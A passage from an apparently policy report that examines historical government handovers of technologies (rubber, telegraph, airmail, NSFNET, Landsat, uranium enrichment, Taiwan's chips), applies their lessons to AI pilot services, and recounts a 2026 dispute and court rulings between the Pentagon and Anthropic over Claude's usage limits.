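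*Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), an economist's study for a Senate subcommittee, reports that every general-purpose plant except the one in Los Angeles received a single bid, from the company that had been running it for the government. Only Standard Oil of New Jersey and its affiliates bid for the butyl plants. Butadiene, the main ingredient of general-purpose rubber, had more uses, and 15 bidders competed for eight plants. Even there, all but one of the winners had links to the previous operator.

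Solo blames patents in particular. The operating companies had built their own patented processes into the state's plants, so a newcomer might have to pay royalties to the firm it outbid. Standard Oil alone listed 163 patents on butyl. The commission gave bidders the companies' patent claims but did not say which were valid, apparently because the government didn't know. Truman's advisers had recommended limiting how much capacity one firm could buy and publicly defining a "reasonable" royalty, but the 1953 sale included neither measure.

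Solo also suggests that the companies may have agreed not to bid against each other, but he has no direct evidence. He was a committed critic who had formed his main conclusions by 1951, before the sale. Still, his figures on who bid are specific, and they show that requiring competition does not create it. By the time officials advertised the plants, they had given the operators more than a decade to become the natural buyers.

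### Competition, security and research afterwards

After the sale, a few large oil and tyre companies owned the industry. Standard Oil and its licensees had a monopoly on butyl, which is hard to reconcile with the criterion on unreasonable control. Solo nevertheless described the new owners as vigorous firms that might yet compete, and the next few years gave that view some support. Firestone News (1957) told the company's employees that Firestone had bought plants with a combined capacity of 129,600 long tons in 1955 and had substantially increased that capacity by early 1957.

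This growth probably protected the country's rubber supply better than the security clause did. An owner had 180 days to restart production after a formal request, and could get an indefinite extension if it could not find workers or materials. Both would be scarce in an emergency, so Solo thought the clause would fail when the government most needed it. The commission had relied mainly on growing commercial demand, and Solo agreed that this was a better guarantee.

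The effect on research is less clear because the government's programme had already paid companies and universities for years without finding a synthetic equivalent of natural rubber. Goodrich, Goodyear and Firestone found one with their own money around the time of the sale. Solo thought that public funding had removed the profit motive and the threat of competition, and that no technically competent official was in charge to demand results. Streb, who compared the American and German rubber programmes, found that the American patent-sharing agreement led firms to hold back advanced inventions. This fits the theory of Hart and colleagues, in which people who have to share the gains from an improvement put less effort into it.

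After the sale, the government let its research contracts with companies lapse. It moved the university contracts to the National Science Foundation, and an expert commission recommended ending the programme of about $1 million a year in June 1956. In August 1957 the government sold its rubber laboratories in Akron, which had cost over $2 million to build, to Firestone for about $760,000. Solo regretted the sale because he thought the state needed its own scientists to judge what companies told it. Neither law had included a condition that the state keep that ability.

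### The two lists and an AI service

The table sets the American conditions beside a possible version for an AI service. The last column marks whether there is a clear equivalent.

| Condition | Barge line, 1928 | Rubber, 1953 | AI service | Clear equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surroundings are ready | Channels and terminals | None | Usable records, secure log-in, links to other systems | Yes |
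| Fair access to what the service depends on | Joint rates with railways | None for patents | Same access to government data for all suppliers | Yes |
| Several capable buyers | Willing private carriers | Competent buyers, none in unreasonable control | Several suppliers that pass the same tests | Yes |
| No buyer that would rather close it | No railways | Intent to make rubber | No company with a rival product | No |
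| Continued service | Bond for a similar service | Ten-year clause | Minimum results on agreed tasks, and a bond | Partly |
| Fair value | Independent appraisal | Full fair value | Price for code, tests and usage data | Not on a rented model |
| Minimum capacity | None | 543,000 long tons a year | Staff and computers in reserve | No |
| Right to take it back | None after a sale | Leased plants only | Code, data and a second supplier | Partly |
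| Data protection | None | None | Limits on what the buyer can see, keep and use for training | New condition |

Before handing over an AI pilot, the department should use its own tasks to check that there are several capable buyers, because several companies can have excellent general models and only one may handle council planning records well. It also needs to prevent the kind of advantage that rubber companies gained from running the plants, since the company that supplies the pilot will know which questions people ask, which instructions work and where the system fails. The department should own that information from the start, or have the right to share it with other bidders. It should keep some test questions secret, since a supplier can tune its system to questions it has seen.

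**Buyers with a rival product.** Congress could bar railways from buying the government's barge line because others could run barges. Almost every company that could run a large AI service already sells its own assistant and may want to move the users there. Banning these companies would leave few buyers, and those would probably rent their models from the banned companies. A department can instead require the buyer to keep the service running for a minimum period, but the buyer may still want to move the users.

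**Continued service.** The barge law's requirement of "substantially similar" service is a poor standard for a product that changes every few months, since users may be better off with something different. The contract can instead specify results, such as the error rate for each important kind of case, and let the company change the model. The bond should cover what a failure would cost users and the department. At $60 an hour, just the 23,000 hours estimated earlier for retrieving files from NIPRGPT would cost about $1.4 million.

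**Fair value.** A service like Redbox would have little to sell except its usage records, and selling those could break promises made to its users. A model the state had trained itself would be worth more, but its value would fall quickly. The rubber commission took 14 months from advertising the plants to recommending the sales. The price of using models has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. If the cost of matching a model fell as fast, a rival could match a £100 million model for about £7 million to £15 million after 14 months.

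Congress could measure minimum capacity in tons of rubber because a country short of tyres needs factories. Companies can copy software and run it in many places, so a government rarely has to worry about a shortage of chatbots. It may have to worry about a shortage of computing power in a crisis, when every customer wants it at once. For a benefits service, the scarcest reserve is probably staff who know the rules and can answer the phones if the system fails.

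**The right to take it back.** The president could end the leases on some rubber equipment and recover it if the national interest required. Unlike a plant, an AI service comes back as code, records and instructions, which are useless without engineers and a model to run them on. The department could test whether it could take a service back by running it on a different supplier's model for a week each year. If it can't do that, the clause has the same weakness as the 180-day promise on rubber. The section after next covers further problems raised by companies' control over the underlying model.

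An AI advice service collects accounts of debt, illness and family breakdown, so users should be able to refuse the transfer of their records. The contract should also specify whether the buyer may train models on anything users type. These protections should apply even if the government sells nothing and only replaces its own tool with a commercial one. Congress had no reason to consider data protection for the barge company, which learned little about its customers that could hurt them.

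### How many conditions are worth having?

Each condition lowers the price or puts off buyers. A drafting assistant needs few conditions because many companies sell one, users can tell when it works badly, and a department can switch, so competition mostly does what the conditions would do. Redbox met the conditions that mattered because it had several commercial substitutes and little stored data to transfer.

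A tool such as Caddy, which helped charity advisers, needs more protection in the contract because few firms may want to run it, the person seeking help can't judge the answers, and the government or a charity may be the only customer. If no supplier will accept the necessary conditions at a reasonable price, that is evidence for keeping the service public.

Someone also has to decide when the conditions are met. The barge line had sensible conditions but no deadline, and it stayed public for 25 years. The rubber commission had a deadline and a default that made delay unattractive. It finished on time, though it also had a profitable product to sell in a growing market. The deadline did not produce competing bids, because officials had left the patents unsettled. For an AI pilot, the department should settle who owns the code, tests and records before launch, and set a date for a decision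 once it has seen the results. If no acceptable supplier has come forward by then, the default should be to close the pilot or fund it properly as a public service.

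## What happened after governments handed new technologies over?

Congress set conditions before it sold its barge line and its rubber plants, but users care about the service they get afterwards. Six other handovers, from 1847 to 1998, show more about what followed: the telegraph, airmail, the NSFNET internet backbone, Landsat satellite images, uranium enrichment and Taiwan's first chip factory. The results ranged from a world-leading chip industry to a bankruptcy.

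### The telegraph in America and Britain

In 1843 Congress gave Samuel Morse $30,000 to build an experimental telegraph line of about 40 miles between Washington and Baltimore. It carried its first public message in May 1844 and opened to paying customers in April 1845 under the Post Office. After six months it had cost more than $3,000 to run and earned a few hundred dollars, according to *Cave Johnson*, the U.S. Postal Service's biography of the postmaster general at the time.

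Johnson doubted that the line could pay for itself at any price, but he still advised Congress to keep and extend it. He expected the telegraph to take over much of the Post Office's most important business, and he feared what speculators might do with it if it were privately owned. Morse also wanted federal ownership. American Heritage's *The Selling Of Samuel Morse* (2025) describes private ownership as something he had tried to prevent for almost a decade. At the end of 1845 he offered to sell the telegraph to the government for $100,000, and the government refused.

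Congress had just cut postage rates and the Post Office was running a large deficit, so another loss-making service had little appeal. The Magnetic Telegraph Company took over the line in 1847. The U.S. Postal Service's *Telegraph* (2008) records a sale on 4 March, but the agency's biography of Johnson describes a lease.

The pilot line was too short to be a good test of demand. A history from the Postal Regulatory Commission, which oversees the American mail, says the line needed to reach Philadelphia, or preferably New York, to prove itself, and that most opponents in the Senate failed to see this. By the middle of 1846, lines joined New York to Boston, Buffalo, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Washington. Congress therefore had better evidence of demand than the pilot could provide, months before the government gave up the line.

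Private ownership of the telegraph brought fierce competition at first. According to Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry*, by 1851 there were 75 companies with 21,147 miles of wire, and four of them competed between New York and Buffalo, where prices fell by more than half. But a message from Boston to St Louis could pass through five companies, and none of them took responsibility if it got lost or garbled. Mergers solved that problem but let the survivors charge more. In 1857 the six largest firms agreed to divide the country between them, and by 1866 Western Union had over 90 percent of the market.

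Western Union's average price still fell, from $1.09 a message in 1867 to 30 cents in 1900, although prices in general also dropped. Between 30 and 40 percent of its revenue was profit. It gave large discounts to businesses and charged individuals high rates, so social messages made up less than 5 percent of its traffic.

Congress tried to keep the option of taking the telegraph back. An 1866 law let telegraph companies build along post roads and across public land. In return, after 1871 the government could buy any company that accepted these terms, at a price set by a five-person committee. The government never used this right, although members of Congress introduced at least 100 bills for a postal telegraph before 1900 and committees reported in favour at least 12 times. Western Union's lobbyists blocked nearly all of the bills. President Woodrow Wilson put the telegraph under the Post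 Office during the First World War, but Congress voted in July 1919 to return it to its owners.

Britain instead moved its telegraphs from private companies to the government. In *The Telegraph Act, 1868*, the UK Parliament declared that the private service was insufficient and that many important districts had none, and it agreed to pay the main companies twenty times their latest annual profit. The Post Office took over early in 1870, on 28 January according to Grace's Guide's *Postal Telegraphs* and on 5 February according to *The British State Telegraphs* (1907), a critical study by a former University of Chicago economist.

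Ministers first put the cost of taking over the telegraphs at $15 million to $20 million (the study gives its figures in dollars), but the state paid about $40 million. About half of the overrun came from the telegraph companies, which turned down the government's first two offers and received about $29 million. The rest came from the railways, which owned the land under most of the wires and could have demanded better terms, or started their own service, when the leases ran out. The government had allowed $3.5 million for buying out these rights but paid $10 million to $11 million. Scudamore, the Post Office official behind the estimates, admitted to a committee of MPs that when the bill had its second reading, he had not known the terms of the companies' agreements with the railways.

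The number of messages rose from about 6.5 million in 1869 to 26.5 million in 1879–80, as Scudamore had predicted. But he badly underestimated running costs, which he expected to take 51 to 56 percent of revenue and which by 1901 had averaged 92.5 percent. *The British State Telegraphs* blames a loss-making rate for newspapers and Parliament, which cut the charge almost in half and raised wages under pressure from staff who could vote. The figures come largely from official reports, but the explanation reflects the economist's hostility to public ownership.

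The table compares the two systems. The American message figures cover only Western Union, and the British figures are for financial years, ending with 1902–03.

| | United States (private) | Britain (state) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages around 1870 | 9.2 million | 9.9 million |
| Messages around 1880 | 29.2 million | 26.5 million |
| Messages around 1900 | 63.2 million | 92.5 million |
| Messages per person around 1900 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
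| Profit or loss per message around 1900 | profit of 9 to 12 cents | loss of about 3 cents, with interest |

American senders paid roughly ten cents of profit on each message, while British taxpayers covered a loss of about three cents. On these figures the British public got the better deal, at least on telegrams, but the comparison overstates Britain's advantage because American messages travelled much further, which cost more, and Americans were turning to the telephone sooner. *A Comparison of the Postal Telegraph Movement* (2000) concludes that Britain's state telegraph was cheap and accessible but ran a large deficit and held back the telephone. The government had a reason to hold the telephone back, since each call could replace a telegram, and it charged the main telephone company royalties for competing with the state telegraph.

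### Airmail and the beacons

The Post Office began regular airmail between Washington and New York on 15 May 1918, using Curtiss biplanes. The Post Office needed two more years to fly mail across the whole country, according to Air & Space. The U.S. Postal Service reports that 34 airmail pilots died between 1918 and 1927. No company was ready to do this work. Salem Press' *Great Events from History* says aircraft makers had no incentive to develop commercial planes. Half of the 98 planes in service at the end of 1921 were army surplus that the Post Office had refurbished for $2,000 each.

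The Post Office also built what the planes needed on the ground. The FAA's *Airmail Comes of Age* describes a 2,612-mile route from New York to San Francisco with 17 main landing fields, each with its own radio station. In 1923 work began on lighting the route so pilots could fly at night.

Railway owners complained that the government's airmail service was taking their business. They found an ally in Clyde Kelly, who chaired the House Post Office Committee and largely represented railway interests, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Airmail*. The complaints fit Cohen and Noll's theory, but the service did not close. Kelly's law of 2 February 1925 let the Post Office hire private airlines to fly the mail.

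The Post Office handed over airmail in stages, beginning with short routes that fed the main line. By the end of 1926, 11 of the 12 contracted routes were operating, and by September 1927 private contractors were flying all the mail. Contractors got some of the planes, and cities got most of the airports. The Department of Commerce took over the radio stations, 89 emergency fields and 405 beacons, so the federal government kept the facilities that every airline needed but no single airline would have wanted to pay for.

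Boeing Air Transport and National Air Transport, which carried some of the first contract mail, later became part of United Airlines. Private aviation grew quickly, but mail contracts continued to support it, so the handover redirected public spending without ending it. The handover also left room for favouritism, and in 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt's administration cancelled the contracts over claims that officials had divided them among chosen airlines. The Army flew the mail for a few months, and several of its pilots died before private airlines took over again under stricter rules.

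A similar division can work for software. When the Incubator for AI closed Parlex, it kept Lex, which can connect any company's AI model to British legislation.

### An internet backbone with replacements ready

The National Science Foundation (NSF), an American agency that funds research, started NSFNET in 1985 to give universities access to five supercomputers. Its backbone carried traffic between smaller networks across the country. NSFNET connected 217 networks in July 1988 and more than 50,000 by April 1995. NSF limited the backbone to research and education, so companies that wanted to sell internet access to other customers had to build their own long-distance networks. This rule left most of the market to private investors, whereas cheap government rubber had discouraged private investment in that industry.

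NSF closed its NSFNET backbone without selling anything. Merit Network, which ran the backbone, describes the plan in *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019). NSF published a draft in 1992 for the community to comment on, and invited bids in May 1993. Early in 1994 it chose Sprint, MFS Datanet and Bellcore to run exchange points where commercial networks could pass traffic to each other. It paid Merit and an institute at the University of Southern California for a routing service, and MCI to build a faster network for researchers. Merit kept the old backbone running for another year while users moved. NSF shut it down at midnight on 30 April 1995, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSFNET Backbone Decommissioned* (1995).

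This was much gentler than the Air Force's exit from NIPRGPT, which gave users three weeks. NSF also replaced each function separately. Commercial networks could carry ordinary traffic, but nobody was likely to build a research network or neutral exchange points without being asked, so NSF paid for those.

The internet grew enormously after NSFNET closed, though the closure may have contributed little to that growth. In Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone*, Michael Kende writes that nobody can know what would have happened if NSFNET had stayed open. Netscape had just released its web browser, and web traffic would probably have surged on the commercial networks anyway. Kende still has little doubt that the way NSF replaced the backbone helped a great deal. In *This year marks the 30th anniversary of the fully commercial internet*, Kende (2025) credits commercial forces with the growth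 in investment and innovation since.

NSF left one gap by setting no rules for how networks connected to each other. Kende was struck by the lack of any such regulation when he reviewed the merger of the network companies MCI and WorldCom for the Federal Communications Commission in 1997. A company that owned most of the backbone could have refused to exchange traffic with smaller rivals, or charged them heavily for it. The internet avoided the consolidation seen in the telegraph industry, which went from 75 companies to one dominant firm in 15 years, partly because each network needed connections that others controlled.

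### Selling pictures of the Earth

The United States has photographed the world's land from Landsat satellites since 1972. The Congressional Research Service's *Landsat* explains that the images are valuable partly because they can be compared over decades. They help companies look for oil and scientists track the environment. According to Resources for the Future's *Remote Sensing of Earth from Space*, this mix of private and public uses led to the long argument over who should pay.

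Congress decided that customers should pay, and passed the Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act on 17 July 1984. In October 1985 the Earth Observation Satellite Company (EOSAT) took over Landsats 4 and 5 under a government contract. According to a 1992 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, the contract let EOSAT set the price of images from Landsats 1 to 6.

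EOSAT had to sell images of limited quality in a small market, against a state-backed French rival with better ones. Many of the people who wanted the images were scientists and public agencies, and the commercial price kept many of them away. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the Pentagon had issued rules to stop Landsat images from having military value. Those rules did not bind France, which launched its first SPOT satellite in 1986 and set up a firm to sell the pictures.

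On 28 October 1992 Congress repealed the 1984 law. It found that full commercialisation of Landsat could not be achieved "within the foreseeable future", though it kept this as a long-term goal. It also blamed uncertain funding and organisation, which it had partly caused, for putting the programme in doubt. A year later, Landsat 6 failed at launch, leaving the programme with two satellites that had each been in orbit for about a decade.

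Landsat took longer to return to public control than the law suggests. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, show that the contract for Landsats 4 and 5 passed to another agency, the US Geological Survey, in 1998. The private operator kept running satellites until mid-2001.

In 2008 the Geological Survey made all the images free. According to PolicyRisk, an unsigned reference site, each scene had cost $600 until then, and downloads afterward rose from about 25,000 scenes a year to millions. The exact numbers may not be reliable, but a large increase is plausible. At $600 each, 25,000 scenes would have brought in $15 million a year, far too little to build satellites that cost hundreds of millions. The price had kept out most potential users while contributing little to the budget.

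Private firms did find a market for a different kind of satellite image. After 1992 the government licensed companies to launch satellites that could show objects a metre across or smaller. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*, written after the September 2001 attacks, describes the industry as growing but still short of its early supporters' hopes.

The records of an AI pilot may be like the Landsat archive. A set of test questions about benefit rules, with answers checked by experts, would be useful to many departments and researchers but worth little to any one buyer. A department that sold it would probably raise a small sum and lose most of the users.

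### Uranium and the Russian warheads

Enriching uranium raises its share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, a little for power stations and a lot for bombs. In 1992 Congress moved the government's enrichment business into a new government corporation, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which opened on 1 July 1993. According to Government Executive (1997), USEC was meant to ensure a domestic supply of enriched uranium, compete with foreign producers like a business, and prepare the operation for sale.

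In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy, over 20 years, 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from nuclear warheads Russia was dismantling, diluted into reactor fuel. USEC, still state-owned, signed the contract as the American buyer in January 1994.

The fuel from Russia competed with the fuel that USEC made in its own plants. A public corporation could accept lower profits in return for fewer warheads, but a private company would gain by buying less Russian uranium when it was expensive and by keeping other importers out. Critics pointed out this conflict before the government sold USEC, but the government kept the company as importer anyway.

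Congress set criteria for the sale in 1996. At a later hearing, the U.S. House examined whether the Clinton administration had followed them when it chose to sell the whole company on the stock market. USEC became private on 23 July 1998, and the government received about $1.9 billion, around $800 million more than estimated. GAO's *Uranium Enrichment* credits the higher price to Congress's decision to put the treasury secretary in charge of the sale. Earlier, an investment bank had told Congress that a sale could raise more than $5 billion. William Timbers, the banker who presented that figure, later became USEC's chief executive.

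So the taxpayer did fairly well on price, but the disarmament agreement suffered. By October 2000 USEC's shares had lost over 60 percent of their value, according to GAO. In 1999 the company threatened to stop acting as the buyer of Russian uranium, and it did not withdraw the threat until December. Government Executive (2001) reported that nearly half of the enriched uranium USEC sold each year came from Russia, so without that supply its customers might have had to turn to foreign suppliers. GAO also criticised the administration for failing to monitor the company adequately. Nuclear Engineering International quoted the auditors' view that USEC had tried to balance commercial and security interests, and reported that the auditors wanted USEC replaced.

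The agreement survived. In its first six years of deliveries, USEC took fuel made from nearly 100 tonnes of Russian warhead uranium, the equivalent of about 4,000 warheads. Nuclear Engineering International reported that this was ahead of the original schedule. The schedule must have started slowly, since an even pace would have meant 150 tonnes by then, but deliveries reached the full 500 tonnes in 2013. The conflict of interest gave the company leverage over the government, took up officials' time and worried them, but there is no good evidence that it left any warheads intact.

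The public also kept paying after the sale. Before the sale, the Energy Department had transferred about 45,000 tonnes of natural uranium to USEC, and about a fifth of it turned out to contain too much technetium, a radioactive metal, for use in fuel. GAO's *U.S. Enrichment Corporation Privatization* (2006) describes the agreements under which the department compensated the company for cleaning it. In 2011 GAO found that later uranium deals between the department and USEC had broken federal fiscal law, because the department had not paid the value of the proceeds into the Treasury.

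USEC stopped enriching uranium at its last plant, in Paducah, Kentucky, in 2013. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged that September as Centrus Energy. The Russian deal was at most part of the cause. The old plants used enormous amounts of electricity, and demand for reactor fuel had dropped after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. The closure left the United States reliant on imports and on a European-owned plant in New Mexico for commercial enrichment. A secure domestic supply had been one of the original aims, and the sale had left it to a single company with ageing plants.

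### Taiwan's pilot plant

Taiwan had no semiconductor industry in the early 1970s. The government sought a licence from 14 American companies and chose RCA, which charged $3.5 million, according to DigiTimes. Engineers from the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a public research body, trained at RCA for a year and opened a demonstration factory in 1977. Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance* reports that within six months about 70 percent of the factory's chips worked, compared with 50 percent at RCA's own factories. By 1978 the ITRI factory was making over a million chips a year, mainly for electronic watches.

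The factory had to show that mass production could pay before the technology moved to private industry, according to an oral history from the Computer History Museum (2012). Few of the AI pilots described earlier had a goal that clear.

ITRI was still a research laboratory and could not raise money to expand, so in 1980 it created United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) and built it a more advanced plant. Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024) describes how part of the factory's team moved to UMC and took the factory's technology with them. Few private investors wanted to join, so the government and state banks supplied much of the capital and later sold their shares, according to Taipei Times' *Oct. 27 to Nov. 2* (2025).

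Seven years later the government repeated the approach on a larger scale. In 1985 it had recruited Morris Chang, an experienced chip executive, to head ITRI. In 1987 the state, the Dutch electronics company Philips and private investors founded Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) (Design & Reuse, *A Brief History of TSMC*, 2012). TSMC makes chips that other companies design and is now the world's largest manufacturer of that kind.

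The public shareholding funded a company that private investors thought too risky, and it gave the state a share of any profit. The US government gave up such a share when it sold all of USEC at once. However, a state that holds shares also loses its money if the company fails. And although the transfer of technology went smoothly, UMC at first lagged well behind its foreign competitors.

A government that trains its own AI model could copy this by moving the team into a company and keeping shares in it. The approach suits a pilot with skilled people and its own technology. It would not have helped Redbox much, because Redbox ran on rented models.

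### Six cases and a pattern

The table sets out the conditions in each case at about the time of the handover.

| Handover | Competition | Customers outside government | Security duties | Rights the public kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph, 1847 | Many firms, then one dominant by 1866 | Many | None | From 1866, an option to buy, never used |
| Airmail, 1925–27 | Bids for contracts | Few at first | None | Contracts, beacons and radio stations |
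| NSFNET, 1995 | Several commercial networks | Many, growing fast | None | A separate research network |
| Landsat, 1985 | One operator, with a French rival from 1986 | Few | Limits on image quality | Operation under a government contract |
| Uranium, 1998 | One American seller with foreign rivals | Many | Buying Russian warhead uranium | Ownership of the leased plants |
| Taiwan's chips, 1980 | None at home, strong abroad | Many, through exports | None | Shares, and the research institute |

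Private operation worked reasonably well in the four cases where a company could make money by doing what the government wanted. Airlines earned more by flying more mail, and Taiwan's chipmakers earned more by exporting more chips. But EOSAT could earn more only by charging prices that kept scientists away, and USEC's shareholders could lose money on the disarmament agreement. These cases fit Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's theory of incomplete contracts, as do the rubber plants, which had a growing market, and the barge line, which carried unprofitable mixed cargo.

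The amount of competition at the time of handover is not a reliable guide to how well the handover will go. The telegraph industry had plenty of competition in 1851 but hardly any by 1866, while Taiwan's first chipmaker had no domestic competitors and did well by competing with strong foreign ones. The number of customers outside government isn't a reliable guide either. Airmail had few but survived because the government kept paying for it, while the uranium handover went badly despite having many. If Congress had funded Landsat as steadily as it paid for airmail, EOSAT might have lasted longer, though its images would still have been too expensive for many scientists.

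On this reading, an office chatbot is fairly safe to hand over, because suppliers already compete for ordinary customers and gain when the tool improves. A service that advises people on benefits is closer to Landsat, since the users who need it most can't pay. The hardest case would be a company that sells AI models and also tests its competitors' models for the government. Like USEC, it would have a commercial reason to do its security work badly, and the government might have few alternatives.

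Six cases can't prove any of this. Even if each of the four conditions in the table had only two settings, they could combine in 16 ways, so six cases will fit many different explanations. The cases are also well known. Taiwan is on the list because TSMC succeeded, and Landsat and USEC are on it because Congress held hearings about what went wrong. Handovers that succeeded or failed quietly leave fewer histories. A proper test would start from a complete list of the technologies that governments handed over in some period, chosen before anyone knew how they turned out.

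The verdicts also depend on when they are made. An observer in 1851 would have praised the private telegraph for its falling prices, but one in 1866 would have worried about a monopoly. USEC looked like a good sale in the summer of 1998. In 1980, few people would have expected a small Taiwanese company that private investors had avoided to be the start of one of the world's most important industries.

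## What happens when a company controls the model a public service runs on?

A government that rents an AI model gives a company some control over the public service without selling anything. The company decides what the model will refuse to do, how long each version stays available and what it costs. The government also has power over the company, because it can cancel the company's contracts and bar it from public work. In 2026 the US government used that power against Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

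### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, the terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see how the Pentagon used the model. Neither side disputed these facts, which come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

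In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label the company a supply-chain risk, a status Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how Claude could be both a danger to the military and so essential that the government had to compel its supply.

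Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the label and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The United States and Israel attacked Iran a day later, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The Pentagon therefore had to remove Claude while relying on it in a war.

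### Who should set the limits?

The government's main argument is that a military can't plan around a supplier that keeps a say over lawful operations. Hegseth said elected leaders, not technology executives, should make those decisions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its limits only if the Pentagon called for permission in real time. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection. Thayer (2026) made the case more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank allied with Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought the Pentagon needed more certainty from a supplier it depends on.

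Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government backed away from that part of its case.

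Amodei's point about weapons rests on testing, which Anthropic is well placed to do. His point about surveillance is a political judgement, and a company has no special authority to make it for the country, though it can refuse to sell. The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it doesn't justify stopping contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to defence, or making NASA turn off a chatbot that edits documents.

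Changing suppliers did not remove the limits either. OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Amodei had called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo, but he runs a rival company. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon accepted much the same terms from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic.

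### Two courts, two rulings

The Pentagon had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's orders on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. She also found that the law before her, which covers sabotage by "an adversary", did not apply to a company openly insisting on contract terms. The day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but not to impose the wider penalties.

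The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., took the other side and in April refused to pause the label. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic estimated the harm at billions of dollars in lost revenue in 2026. On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

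In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticises the decision for reaching far beyond Anthropic. The law firm asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply-chain risk. The worry is especially reasonable for AI companies, since the leading ones all train their models to refuse some requests. If the ruling stands, a company that wants defence work may have to let the Pentagon decide which refusals stay in the model.

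On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026) thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

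For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the rest of the government can buy it. On 27 October GSA agreed a 40 percent discount on Claude usage for public bodies, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. The health department, which had turned Claude off in February, said in October that it intended to buy it without a competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). Anthropic says weekly users of its government product have risen about eightfold since February, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*.

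### What agencies did with running services

Federal agencies, not Anthropic, switched off these services on the president's order, and some did so well before his six-month deadline. The table draws on the court's order, FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* and Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026).

| Agency | What used Claude | What the agency did |
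|---|---|---|
| State Department | StateChat, an internal chatbot | Switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and asked staff to move custom tools by 6 March |
| Treasury | Coding help for about 100 engineers | Moved them to OpenAI and Google tools, and tested xAI's |
| Health and Human Services | A chatbot for all staff | Turned it off almost at once |
| Office of Personnel Management | Drafting and summarising, still in testing | Stopped shortly after the announcement |
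| NASA | A pilot chatbot at one centre, another planned | Ended some access, with no clear replacement |
| Pentagon | Intelligence analysis, among other work | Took about seven months to remove it |

Treasury found the change easy, probably because several companies sell good coding tools and the engineers kept their own code. The State Department had designed StateChat to work with several models, so it could switch to another one. But the replacement, GPT-4.1, was a step back, with training data that ended in May 2024, 13 months before the Claude model's. Staff who had built their own tools on Claude had one week to move them.

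The health department had given Claude to its entire staff only in December. It promised to preserve users' histories, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The department turned Claude off before its AI office told divisions to work out which systems depended on it and what could replace it. That list would have been more useful before the ban. The government couldn't get one from its AI inventory either, because many entries don't name the model, and Treasury's didn't mention Claude.

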